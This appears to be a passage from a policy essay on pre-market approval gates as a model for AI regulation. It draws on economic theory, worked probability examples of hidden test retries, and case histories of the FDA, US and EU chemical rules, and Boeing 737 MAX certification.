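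How far this counts against a gate for AI depends on which gains and losses are counted. Henry and Ottaviani add the company's gains to those of the people the regulator acts for, who are patients in the case of drugs. If an AI model could also harm people who never use it, their losses should be counted too, and would justify a higher standard. But a few months' delay may use up a large part of a model's useful life, because competitors release better ones so quickly. That loss is a reason to keep the required evidence proportionate to the danger.

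### Two passes and ten hidden attempts

Henry and Ottaviani note that their conclusions would still hold if the company saw the results privately and chose which to disclose, provided the regulator could observe how long the research lasted. A small calculation shows why that condition matters.

A regulator believes that a new AI model has a 0.7 chance of being safe, and will approve it only at 95 per cent confidence. A safe model passes a certain kind of test with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3. After one pass, the chance that the model is safe rises to 87.5 per cent. After two independent passes it is

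(0.7 × 0.9²) ÷ (0.7 × 0.9² + 0.3 × 0.3²) = 0.567 ÷ 0.594 ≈ 95.5 per cent,

which is just enough. The price is that 19 per cent of safe models fail at least one of the two tests.

If the developer can secretly attempt each test up to five times and show the regulator only a pass, a safe model will almost certainly pass each test at least once. An unsafe model will pass a given test at least once with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent, and both tests with probability 69 per cent. Two passes then justify only 77 per cent confidence that the model is safe, only slightly above the regulator's initial 70 per cent. A regulator that doesn't know about the extra attempts will still be 95.5 per cent confident and approve the model.

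| What the regulator requires and sees | Safe models approved | Unsafe models approved | Chance that an approved model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, with every attempt reported | 90% | 30% | 87.5% |
| Two passes, with every attempt reported | 81% | 9% | 95.5% |
| Two passes, with up to five hidden attempts at each test | Almost 100% | 69% | 77% |
| Twelve passes, with up to five hidden attempts at each test | Almost 100% | 11% | 95.5% |

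A regulator that knew about the five attempts could compensate by asking for passes on twelve different tests. If attempts were unlimited, any model would eventually pass, and the regulator would learn nothing from a pass.

A developer can have an honest reason to repeat a test, since a safe model may fail by bad luck, and a regulator that sees all the results can allow it. After one pass and one failure, the chance that the model is safe is 50 per cent, and three more passes would raise it to about 96 per cent. The regulator needs the complete record, including the failures. It also needs the tests to be independent, because two similar tests may both miss the same fault, in which case the second pass adds little evidence of safety.

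People may find it hard to allow for hidden selection even when they know it is possible. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports a laboratory experiment in which participants playing researchers could use private information to choose favourable samples. They chose samples largely as theory predicted, but the participants who approved or rejected the results departed significantly from the theory. The researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample.

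A gate gives the regulator a way to enforce a demand for every test result, which a disclosure rule could also make. The regulator can refuse to count any test that the developer did not register before running it. This power is useful given that some drug companies have kept unfavourable trials to themselves. It makes unregistered tests less useful to the developer, but a gate does not by itself reveal tests run on the developer's own computers, so the developer could still rehearse in private and register a test only when it expected to pass.

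The decision to apply also carries information. Suppose the two tests together cost $10 million and the developer reports the results honestly. An unsafe model has a 9 per cent chance of passing, so a developer that knows its model is unsafe gains from applying only if approval is worth more than about $111 million. If approval is worth less than that, the developer won't apply, and the regulator can start out more than 70 per cent confident that any model it receives is safe. When approval is worth more, the regulator cannot take an application as a sign of safety.

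### Why applicants teach the regulator

Once a company has complied with a disclosure rule, it has no further interest in whether officials understand what it sent, and it may even prefer that they don't. An applicant at a gate wants them to understand, because a confused regulator is likely to ask for more evidence or refuse. A product that would earn $1.2 billion a year loses $100 million in sales for each month of waiting, so it makes sense for the applicant to lend the regulator engineers, explain how the tests work and answer questions before anyone asks them. The FDA's former chief counsel described this interest in "educating the FDA" to Stein and Dunlop.

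The information an applicant gives the regulator will favour its own case. A developer has a reason to explain its strong results thoroughly and no comparable reason to explain why a test might have missed something. The regulator still learns from these explanations, but it needs another source to check them against, such as its own experiments or a competitor's application. Delay also gives companies a reason to lobby for an easier standard, which costs them less than further research.

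A gate also changes the evidence that companies produce. Carpenter and Ezell argue that because the regulator's standard is usually higher than the company's own, companies test more than they otherwise would and follow the regulator's methods more closely. Common methods let officials compare results across companies, which voluntary reports seldom allow. According to *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), whether the additional testing is worth its cost depends partly on how far the information is a public good. If one developer's tests reveal a danger common to many AI models, everyone benefits, though only that developer paid for the tests.

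Companies that expect to seek approval again have another reason to be honest. Drug companies make more money from new products than from old ones, partly because patents expire, so even a profitable company depends on future approvals. Carpenter and Ezell say that good standing with the regulator can improve the chance of approval and shorten the wait. An AI developer caught hiding a failed test would risk the profit from every later model as well as the one under review.

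Leading AI developers release new models often, so this incentive should be strong for them. It would be weaker for a start-up with a single product, or for a company that expected one model to put it so far ahead that later approvals hardly mattered. There is also less evidence for this incentive than for the others, since Carpenter notes that most of the mathematical theories leave out repeated dealings.

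### When a gate adds nothing

The regulator learns very little from a gate if the required tests do not separate safe products from unsafe ones. Suppose that, in the calculation above, an unsafe model passed each test with probability 0.85 instead of 0.3. Two honest passes would then raise the regulator's confidence only from 70 per cent to about 72 per cent, and the developer would still have paid for the tests and been delayed. Such a gate might be worse than no gate if the public took approval as a sign of safety.

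The incentives also disappear if the regulator cannot refuse approval. Officials may lack the legal power, or the product may be so popular or so important to the government that everyone expects approval whatever the evidence. The company then has no reason to produce more than the minimum evidence, and the gate amounts to a disclosure rule with a waiting period. Some existing gates come close to this because they require so little data.

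A gate also brings out little information when refusal is nearly certain. In Henry and Ottaviani's theory, if the company and the regulator both start with a low enough opinion of a product, the company does no research at all, because no standard the regulator could sensibly accept would make research worthwhile. A regulator learns most when approval is uncertain and depends on the evidence.

Finally, a developer may be able to avoid the gate. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models in stages, recommends gates partly because they promote transparency and compliance. But the first difficulty it lists is that a developer might deploy a model without permission, for instance inside the company. A developer that can profit from using the model internally or releasing it in another country loses less if approval is refused, so it has less reason to supply evidence. In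 Carpenter and Ting's theory, a company that doesn't apply for approval abandons its product. If an AI developer can use its model without applying, the developers with the worst results have the most reason not to apply, so the models that regulators see will be safer on average than those in use.

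## Did drug approval make the FDA better informed, and at what cost?

So far the case for gates has rested mostly on mathematical models, but the FDA has operated a gate since 1938. The AI Now Institute puts the FDA's 2024 budget at $7.2 billion, while the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces much of the law that applies to American AI companies, had $430 million in 2023. The FDA grew out of a group of government chemists who could not keep a medicine off the market and often learned that one was dangerous only after it had hurt people.

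### How the agency gained its powers

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 dealt mainly with labels. Manufacturers had to declare certain dangerous ingredients, such as opium, but they did not have to test a medicine or tell the government about it before selling it.

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company began selling Elixir Sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company had checked the product's flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity, and more than 100 people died. The FDA could seize the product only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol. Nearly all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists searched for the bottles.

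Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. The FDA then had 60 days to object, which it could extend to 180. If it did nothing, the company could start selling, so an overworked agency would approve drugs by default.

Thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe, reached this gate in September 1960. The application went to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the FDA the month before. Kelsey thought the safety evidence was thin and kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. In February 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage. She questioned the applicant, the William S. Merrell Company, about it, and later asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. By the end of the year, doctors in Germany and Australia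 had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. The gate gave Kelsey time, but the decisive facts came from doctors abroad, not the applicant.

The 1938 law also let companies hand out unapproved drugs for research. Merrell had sent more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets to over 1,000 American doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. The FDA didn't learn how widely Merrell had distributed the drug until after the disaster.

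Amendments in 1962 required companies to submit their plans to the FDA before testing a drug on people. Companies also had to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the drug worked, and they could no longer start selling it just because the agency had not objected.

The new rule also applied to drugs already on sale. The FDA did not have enough experts to re-examine everything it had let onto the market since 1938, so in 1966 it asked for help from the National Academy of Sciences, which set up 30 panels of outside specialists. By 1984 the agency had found 2,225 of the 3,443 products effective and 1,051 not effective, with 167 still undecided. "Not effective" meant that the company lacked adequate evidence, so some of those drugs may have worked. Still, nearly a third of the products had been sold without good evidence for their claims. The FDA had not known this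 because the 1938 law did not require anyone to establish whether a drug worked.

The FDA found it harder to remove a drug than to refuse one. After the panels criticised Panalba, a combination antibiotic, its manufacturer Upjohn went to court to keep it on sale, citing its popularity with doctors. An appeals court sided with the FDA in 1970, ruling that commercial success was not evidence that a drug worked.

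### From reviews to authority

Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA, that the agency's knowledge and its powers reinforced each other. Applications brought in data that nobody outside the company had seen. Reviewers read applications from many competing companies, so they could compare the companies' methods and learn which kinds of trial were misleading. This expertise earned the agency a reputation among doctors, scientists and politicians, and Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide greatly improved it. Congress then trusted the agency with more authority, which brought in more data.

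In the 1950s, FDA reviewers were already asking companies whether their drugs worked, although the statute mentioned only safety. Companies had good reason to answer, since the same reviewers would decide on their applications. In Carpenter's account, the 1962 amendments partly wrote existing practice into law.

This is a persuasive explanation of how an agency can learn, but without a comparable agency that had no gate, we cannot tell how much of the FDA's expertise came from the gate. Over the same decades, medicine adopted the randomised trial, the drug industry grew enormously and Congress gave the agency more money. FDA staff would probably have become more expert even under a weaker law. Canada also reviewed new drugs before sale, yet it let thalidomide onto the market in 1961, so a gate did not always help. The history does show that a regulator can start with little expertise and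 acquire a great deal while running a gate. Better evidence of the gate's effect comes from cases where the same facts went both to the FDA and through some other channel.

### Two records of the same trials

A drug company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use to support an application, and state in advance how it will collect and analyse the data. It later submits the results from those methods, along with raw data that FDA statisticians use to check the analysis. Publication in a medical journal, by contrast, was traditionally voluntary, and authors could choose which results to emphasise.

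In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 antidepressant trials with the journal articles on those trials. The trials covered 12 drugs and involved 12,564 patients. For the eight older drugs, they used paper copies of the reviews that colleagues had obtained under freedom of information law. They searched for a journal article on each trial and asked the manufacturers about any trial for which they could not find one.

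| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive, against the FDA's judgement | No article found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read all of these articles would have concluded that 94 per cent of the trials were positive. The FDA's figure was 51 per cent. In the 11 articles that conflicted with the FDA, the drug had not shown a significant benefit on the outcome chosen in advance, and each article presented another result as if it had been the main one. Nine of those articles left out the original outcome. The drugs also looked more effective in the journals, where their average advantage over a placebo was 0.41 standard deviations, compared with 0.31 in the FDA's files.

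Differences between drugs or patients cannot explain the gap, because both records cover the same trials. The FDA had the failed trials as well as the successful ones, and a regulator needs both to account for repeated attempts. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held back the unfavourable trials or journals had rejected them. They also studied only approved drugs, so their figures exclude trials of drugs that companies abandoned.

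They compared a gate with voluntary publication, which leaves open whether a legal duty to publish would have worked as well. A 2007 law imposed that duty on many American trials. Breaking it could lead to a fine, but usually no permission depended on compliance. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) reported in *The Lancet* on 4,209 trials whose results were due on the government's public register. Only 41 per cent had met the one-year deadline, and 64 per cent had reported at all. The government had not fined anyone, so weak enforcement may explain much of the missing and late reporting, and enforcement is easier at a gate.

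The FDA had the antidepressant files long before the doctors who prescribed the drugs learned what was in them. The public knows even less when the FDA turns a drug down. The agency explains a refusal in a complete response letter, which lists the application's problems. In recent years, about 30 per cent of original applications have received one in the first round of review, according to FDA data.

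*Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015), a study led by Peter Lurie, then an FDA associate commissioner, compared these letters with what companies told the public. It covered all 61 applications that first received such a letter from the FDA's drug centre between August 2008 and June 2013. The researchers split the letters and the companies' press releases into separate statements and looked for matches. Companies issued no press release after 18 per cent of the letters, and in another 21 per cent of cases the release matched nothing in the letter, according to BioCentury's *FDA study shows few public disclosures from complete response letters* (2015). Seven letters pointed to high death rates among trial participants, but only one press release mentioned deaths, according to AJMC's *Should FDA's Complete Response Letter Be Public Knowledge?*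 Companies left out 85 per cent of the FDA's concerns about safety and efficacy, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters* (2025).

The brevity of press releases hardly excuses leaving out deaths, even if nobody would expect them to reproduce a technical letter in full. A more serious limitation is that the researchers withheld the names of the companies and drugs because the letters were confidential, so outsiders could not check how they had matched letters to press releases.

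Ten years later the FDA began to publish the letters. It posted more than 200 in July 2025, but Wicks and Butler (2025) pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?* that most were already public because they concerned drugs the agency had later approved. In September the FDA released 89 more, about pending or withdrawn applications, and promised to publish new letters promptly. Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters* (2026) reported that the agency suspended the practice in April 2026 after an unnamed drug company petitioned against it, then posted 14 letters in July. Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the disclosures appeared to have stopped again by November. Much of what the FDA learns from failed applications therefore remains unavailable to patients and to other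 companies that might repeat the same mistakes.

### Delay, deadlines and fees

The approval process that informs the FDA also makes patients wait longer for new drugs. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year had fallen by more than half since the 1962 amendments, and argued that the losses outweighed the gains. Defenders of the law replied that some of the missing drugs would have been useless, and that other countries had seen declines too. But British patients got several valuable medicines, including some heart drugs, years before Americans did.

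Officials also have a reason to be slow. If they approve a drug that kills people, they may have to explain themselves to Congress. People who die while a good drug is under review seldom know that it could have saved them. An agency that depends on its reputation, as Carpenter describes, will tend to fear approving a bad drug more than delaying a good one.

Congress tried to speed up reviews in 1992 by letting the FDA collect fees from drug companies. In return, the agency committed to deadlines. It now aims to decide on 90 per cent of applications for novel drugs within ten months of accepting them for review, or six months for priority drugs, according to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*. The median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster access had saved the equivalent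 of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the possible loss from drugs later withdrawn as unsafe at no more than 56,000 years. If those figures are roughly right, the earlier delays had done patients great harm.

The deadlines may have made some decisions worse. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the drugs approved just before a deadline. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff disputed the data, but in 2012 Carpenter and another group of colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. One explanation is that reviewers hurried. Another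 is that difficult drugs, which cause more safety problems later, tend to take until the deadline to review.

FDA reviewers still decide close to the deadline. The agency estimates that the median time to approval in its 2025 fiscal year was 12 months for standard applications and 8 months for priority ones. Those times equal the deadlines for novel drugs when the initial 60-day filing period is included.

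The fees now pay for roughly two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs, which raises the question of regulatory capture. Congress has to renew the arrangement every five years, and the agency works out its new commitments in discussions that include industry representatives. A company gets no refund if the FDA refuses its drug, so the fee does not directly buy approval. But an agency that depends on this money may give more weight to speed, the companies' main demand. In their Ada Lovelace Institute paper, Stein and Dunlop still recommend mandatory industry fees for an AI regulator, so that it has enough money to judge evidence independently.

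### What got past the gate

Most medical devices face a much easier review than new drugs. Under a 1976 law, a company can sell many kinds of device by showing that they are "substantially equivalent" to devices already on the market. Those older devices may have entered the same way, so a series of small changes can lead to a product unlike anything tested in patients. DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, sold an all-metal artificial hip that the FDA had cleared as substantially equivalent, without a clinical trial. The company recalled it in 2010, after records of operations in other countries showed that it failed unusually often.

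Diana Zuckerman, Paul Brown and Steven Nissen (2011) studied 113 recalls of devices that the FDA considered capable of causing serious harm or death. They found that 71 per cent of the devices had been cleared by similarity and 19 per cent had gone through full approval. Far more devices take the easier route, so these percentages do not show that the average device cleared by similarity is more dangerous. Reviewing every minor change from scratch would be slow and expensive. But the FDA could not have known the hip's failure rate, because nobody had to measure it before sale. AI developers update their models often, so they would probably ask for a similar shortcut.

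The FDA had a full application for OxyContin, a slow-release opioid painkiller made by Purdue Pharma, and still approved a misleading claim about it. The drug's 1995 label said that delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability" of the drug. No clinical study had established this, and the FDA removed the claim in 2001. The medical officer who had overseen the review later took a job at Purdue. The trials had tested pain relief in patients who took the tablets as directed, but much of the harm came from people who crushed the tablets for a faster effect, and from marketing that encouraged doctors to prescribe them widely. A trial before sale could not have measured all of that, but the reviewers could have refused the unsupported claim.

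The FDA can order a company to keep studying a product after approval. In 2011 it approved Oxaydo, another form of oxycodone, on the condition that the manufacturer study whether it deterred abuse as intended. The final report was due in 2016. In 2026 the study was still listed as delayed, and the product had by then been discontinued, according to KFF Health News' *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*.

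Such delays are common. In one sample of 85 post-approval commitments, companies had fulfilled only 26 after five years. KFF Health News found almost 600 studies of drugs and biological products behind schedule in August 2026, including about a third of those in progress. For example, the FDA approved Tavneos, a treatment for rare autoimmune diseases, in 2021 even though its own experts had objected to the limited safety data. The agency required a further safety study of 300 patients, but the manufacturer had enrolled only 21 by the autumn of 2025. Meanwhile, the agency identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug had possibly or probably caused.

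These unfinished studies provide a rough test of how much the approval gate helps the regulator get evidence. The regulator and the companies are the same before and after approval, but a company can't sell a new drug until it has delivered the first set of evidence, and it can keep selling while the second set is late. The test is rough because studies can be harder to carry out after approval. Once doctors can prescribe a drug, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo. A government spokesperson told KFF Health News that delays can have legitimate reasons, and that a late study is not evidence of an unresolved safety problem.

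These studies may soon matter more, because in February 2026 FDA leaders announced that the agency would by default require one clinical trial for approval instead of two. They argued that this would cut costs and bring drugs to patients sooner, and that even several trials can lead to a wrong conclusion. That last point is true, but a second independent trial makes it less likely that an ineffective drug will be approved by chance.

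### Losing staff

The FDA's knowledge depends on its staff, who can leave. In the fiscal year ending September 2025, its drug centre lost a net 1,093 employees and its biologics centre, which reviews products such as vaccines and gene therapies, lost 224 (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA’s drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount*). Both centres had grown the year before. The losses followed the Trump administration's layoffs and a wave of retirements and resignations. The agency said it had lost a fifth of its review staff (Gingery, 2026, *US FDA Says One-Fifth Of Review Staff Lost In 2025*).

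Reviews slowed much less than these numbers might suggest. In June 2025 the FDA missed a deadline for a drug to treat a hereditary disease, and the manufacturer said the agency had blamed a "heavy workload and limited resources". This was apparently the first review delayed by the cuts, according to Axios' *DOGE cuts cause FDA to delay decision on hereditary disease drug* (2025). In the third quarter of 2025, the FDA missed 11 per cent of its deadlines, up from an average of 4 per cent, according to an investment bank's analysis reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA drug delays rise in Q3* (2025).

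Figures for the whole year look better. Endpoints News examined all 53 novel drugs approved in 2025 and found that reviewers had met nearly all their deadlines, according to The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* (2026). That analysis covers only approved drugs, so it would exclude any overdue applications still undecided at the end of the year.

The FDA reported that it was meeting eight of its ten review targets for applications received in fiscal 2025, after meeting all ten the year before. A single late decision in a small category caused each of the two misses. All 22 completed reviews of novel drugs were on time, but another 47 were still pending.

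The agency also blamed staff losses for missing its target on plans to test whether people can use a product, such as an injector, correctly. It answered 86 per cent of these plans on time, short of the required 90. But it had answered only 72 per cent of the previous year's submissions on time, so staff losses can't be the whole explanation.

Rebuilding has been slow. The FDA planned 44 hires for fiscal 2025 but had made 17 by the end of that September and no more by the end of December, according to its *PDUFA and BsUFA Quarterly Hiring Updates*. A government-wide hiring pause had prevented it from advertising jobs to outsiders. It still had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). That month it missed another deadline, for a rare lung disease treatment it had already had for 11 months. Analysts quoted in BioSpace's *FDA will miss rare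 decision deadline for Savara candidate after three-month delay* (2026) called such misses rare and suspected the agency was short of capacity.

The FDA can replace staff more easily than it can replace their experience. At least ten people held the top jobs at its two review centres between the start of 2025 and May 2026, according to BioSpace's *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship* (2026). Several biotechnology companies said that the FDA had reversed its earlier guidance to them. Such reversals weaken one advantage of an approval gate, because a company has less reason to pay for a long trial if the standard may change before the trial ends. Former senior officials Janet Woodcock and Richard Pazdur warned that the agency now lacks expertise, according to Precision Medicine Online's *Former FDA officials express concerns around remaining expertise, political influence at agency*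 (2026).

The deadline figures don't measure that loss of expertise. A reviewer who misses a flaw in a trial can still finish on time, and the consequences may not appear until a warning or withdrawal years later. An AI regulator might lose expertise even faster because AI companies offer high salaries.

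## What happens when a gate asks for little data or lets companies check themselves?

A government that finds drug-style approval too slow or expensive can require less evidence from companies or let them do more of the checking. American law long required very little evidence about new chemicals, and it still lets aircraft manufacturers do much of their own checking.

### Chemicals sold without tests

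Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical. The notice described the chemical, its intended uses and the expected volume, and included any test results the company already had. The company did not have to run any tests. If the EPA took no action within the 90 days, the company could begin production.

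Three decades later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the results. According to its report *Chemical Regulation* (2005), most notices contained no test data, and only about 15 per cent contained health or safety data. Some tests cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or took more than a year. Companies also had a reason not to look for evidence of harm, because they had to hand over whatever they found.

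The EPA could order tests only after finding that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that large amounts of it would reach people or the environment. Showing that a chemical may be dangerous is hard without data about it. By 2005 the agency had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals already on the market when its reviews began in 1979.

For new chemicals, EPA scientists mostly predicted toxicity from tests of molecules with similar structures. European law required some testing, so in 1993 the EPA and the European Union were able to compare the predictions with European test results. The EPA's methods were good at identifying chemicals that break down slowly in the environment, but less good at identifying those that break down quickly. In a 2001 study by the manufacturer PPG Industries, predictions for one group of chemicals were highly accurate for rainbow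 trout but wrong in about a quarter of cases for algae. The EPA thought its methods were more likely to raise false alarms than to miss a danger, though it had only limited studies to support this.

Predicting toxicity takes few resources, and only about 20 per cent of notices went on to a full review. But the predictions depend on earlier tests of similar chemicals, so a law that leads to few tests leaves little data to base them on. EPA officials told GAO that even results showing low toxicity would help improve the predictions.

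The information the EPA received could soon go out of date. Once production began, a company could usually make more of the chemical, or sell it for other uses, without sending another notice. The EPA also generally could not share information with state regulators or foreign governments if the company claimed it was confidential, and about 95 per cent of notices contained such a claim.

Congress changed the law in 2016 so that a company must wait for the EPA to make a finding about a new chemical's risk, and can no longer proceed just because the agency hasn't acted. The EPA can also order tests when it needs them to review a notice, without first finding a possible danger. But the law still sets no minimum list of tests, so officials must decide on every new chemical with whatever data they have or can demand. Reviews slowed badly after the reform, and GAO reported in 2023 that the EPA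 had typically finished fewer than one in ten within 90 days since then.

### "No data, no market"

The European Union has demanded much more since 2007, under a law called REACH. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply data on its hazards. Larger tonnages require more data. The duty also covers substances that were on sale before the law, which companies had to register in stages by 2018. By then they had registered more than 21,000 substances.

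Companies may use older studies or argue from data on similar substances, as the EPA does, so much of this information did not come from new tests. But a European company has to make and justify that argument itself, whereas in the United States the work fell largely to EPA scientists.

REACH is not quite an approval gate, because nobody in government judges the quality of the evidence before sale. The agency checks that the dossier is complete and issues a registration number. It examines only some dossiers in depth, usually later. In 2018 it found that 211 of the 286 dossiers it had examined lacked important safety information. The agency tends to pick dossiers it has reason to doubt, so the share of all dossiers with such gaps was probably lower.

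| Law | Tests required before sale | Official review before sale | If the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1976 to 2016 | None, unless the EPA ordered them | Every notice, mostly using predictions | Production could begin after 90 days |
| US, since 2016 | No fixed list, but the EPA can order tests more easily | Every notice, ending in a finding on risk | The company must wait |
| EU, since 2007 | A list that grows with tonnage | Completeness only | Sales can usually begin after three weeks |

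A company might submit a poor dossier because doing so can cost less than complying. EU law originally required the agency to examine at least 5 per cent of dossiers. Suppose a company leaves out a study costing €400,000 and, if the agency notices, only has to do the study then. With a 5 per cent chance of an examination, leaving it out costs €20,000 on average. Compliance would be cheaper only if the company also faced a fine of more than €7.6 million. In 2020 the EU raised the minimum to 20 per cent, to take effect by the end of 2023 for larger tonnages and 2027 for smaller ones. At that rate, the fine would have to exceed €1.6 million. Real companies also worry about their reputations, and some gaps reflect honest disagreement about what the science requires.

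The European Commission planned to propose a wider revision of REACH in 2025. Its Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected the supporting assessment that autumn, and the Commission had made no proposal by the end of the year.

The European rule brought in far more data than the American one, but requiring data did not ensure that the data were good. An AI regulator that required many test results and read few of them could have the same problem. American officials did at least look at every new chemical, however briefly. They also heard about chemicals made in small amounts, because companies had to file a notice at any volume, according to GAO's *Chemical Regulation: Approaches in the United States, Canada, and the European Union*.

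The US and EU systems differed in more than their data. Scientists knew that asbestos causes cancer, yet in 1991 a federal appeals court struck down the EPA's ban on most uses of it for lack of "substantial evidence". The European Union largely banned it, as GAO later pointed out to Congress. The EPA had to prove its case for restricting a product already on sale, and with asbestos, a lack of test results was not the main obstacle.

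### How manufacturers help to certify their own aircraft

Aviation regulators ask for a great deal of evidence. Before airlines can fly a new type of aircraft in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve its design by issuing a type certificate. The AI approval scheme in *Certified Safe* is modeled mainly on this process. The manufacturer and the FAA agree which safety standards apply and how the manufacturer will show that the design meets each one. The manufacturer then carries out analyses and flight tests, and someone has to decide whether the results show compliance.

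The person who makes an approval decision for the FAA is often an employee of the manufacturer. American law allows the FAA to delegate these decisions, and Boeing pays "authorized representatives" who are supposed to act for the FAA when they make them. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, the FAA asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to review how it had approved the flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports that about 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organisation, while the FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers. The office assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's aircraft programmes, and some were new engineers with little experience of this work.

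A modified aircraft gets a narrower review than a new one. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the plane's twelfth derivative, so Boeing applied to amend the existing certificate. A review for an amendment covers the parts that have changed and the parts those changes affect. This avoids repeating work on proven equipment, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the process dealt poorly with the combined effects of many changes.

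### What Boeing knew about the 737 MAX

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and their size and position made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS could push the nose down without pilot input by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. It acted when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

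In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed a response within four seconds. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, found that Boeing recorded the pilot's result in at least six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018. At least four authorized representatives knew about it. The investigators found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, and no rule required Boeing to do so.

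In mid-2013, Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS and noted in their minutes that if they emphasised it as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They planned to present it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, speed trim, and an authorized representative agreed. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

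Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, but flight tests later showed that the aircraft also handled unacceptably when close to stalling at low speed. On the morning of 30 March 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign that allowed MCAS to act at lower speeds and move the stabiliser further. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House Transportation Committee could not determine whether the pilot knew about it.

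Boeing did not reanalyse what would happen if the redesigned system failed. After a test flight that June, an authorized representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings, and another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. Colleagues discounted both concerns, and the representative did not report them to the FAA.

The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A false sensor reading also triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, and 157 people died in the crash.

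### What reached the FAA

Boeing told the House committee that it had not hidden MCAS from the FAA, and had repeatedly identified the system by name and called it new. The committee accepted in its report that Boeing had provided some information of this kind. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

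The international panel also found that the FAA had known about MCAS but lacked the important details. Boeing had described the software in several documents, which went to separate groups within the agency. Some of the documents still described the version before the redesign. FAA engineers could not have learned from them which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser. The engineers received a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis too late to influence the design, and important assumptions stayed in the company's internal papers.

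In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them, the former chief technical pilot, of fraud in 2022. Whatever the pilots intended, the FAA did not have all the facts about MCAS.

Delegation made it less likely that the agency would find those facts by itself. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans. It had originally kept the approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it passed both to Boeing in December 2016 and January 2017, shortly before certification.

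In principle, delegating routine work frees a regulator's experts to study whatever is new or dangerous, but the FAA depended partly on Boeing to identify those things. The agency gave MCAS little attention because Boeing presented it as a modest addition to an old system. Certification produced 88 issue papers, which record difficult questions for Boeing and the FAA to settle, but none was specifically about MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that fully informed FAA staff would probably have demanded one. That paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail with which pilots raise the nose.

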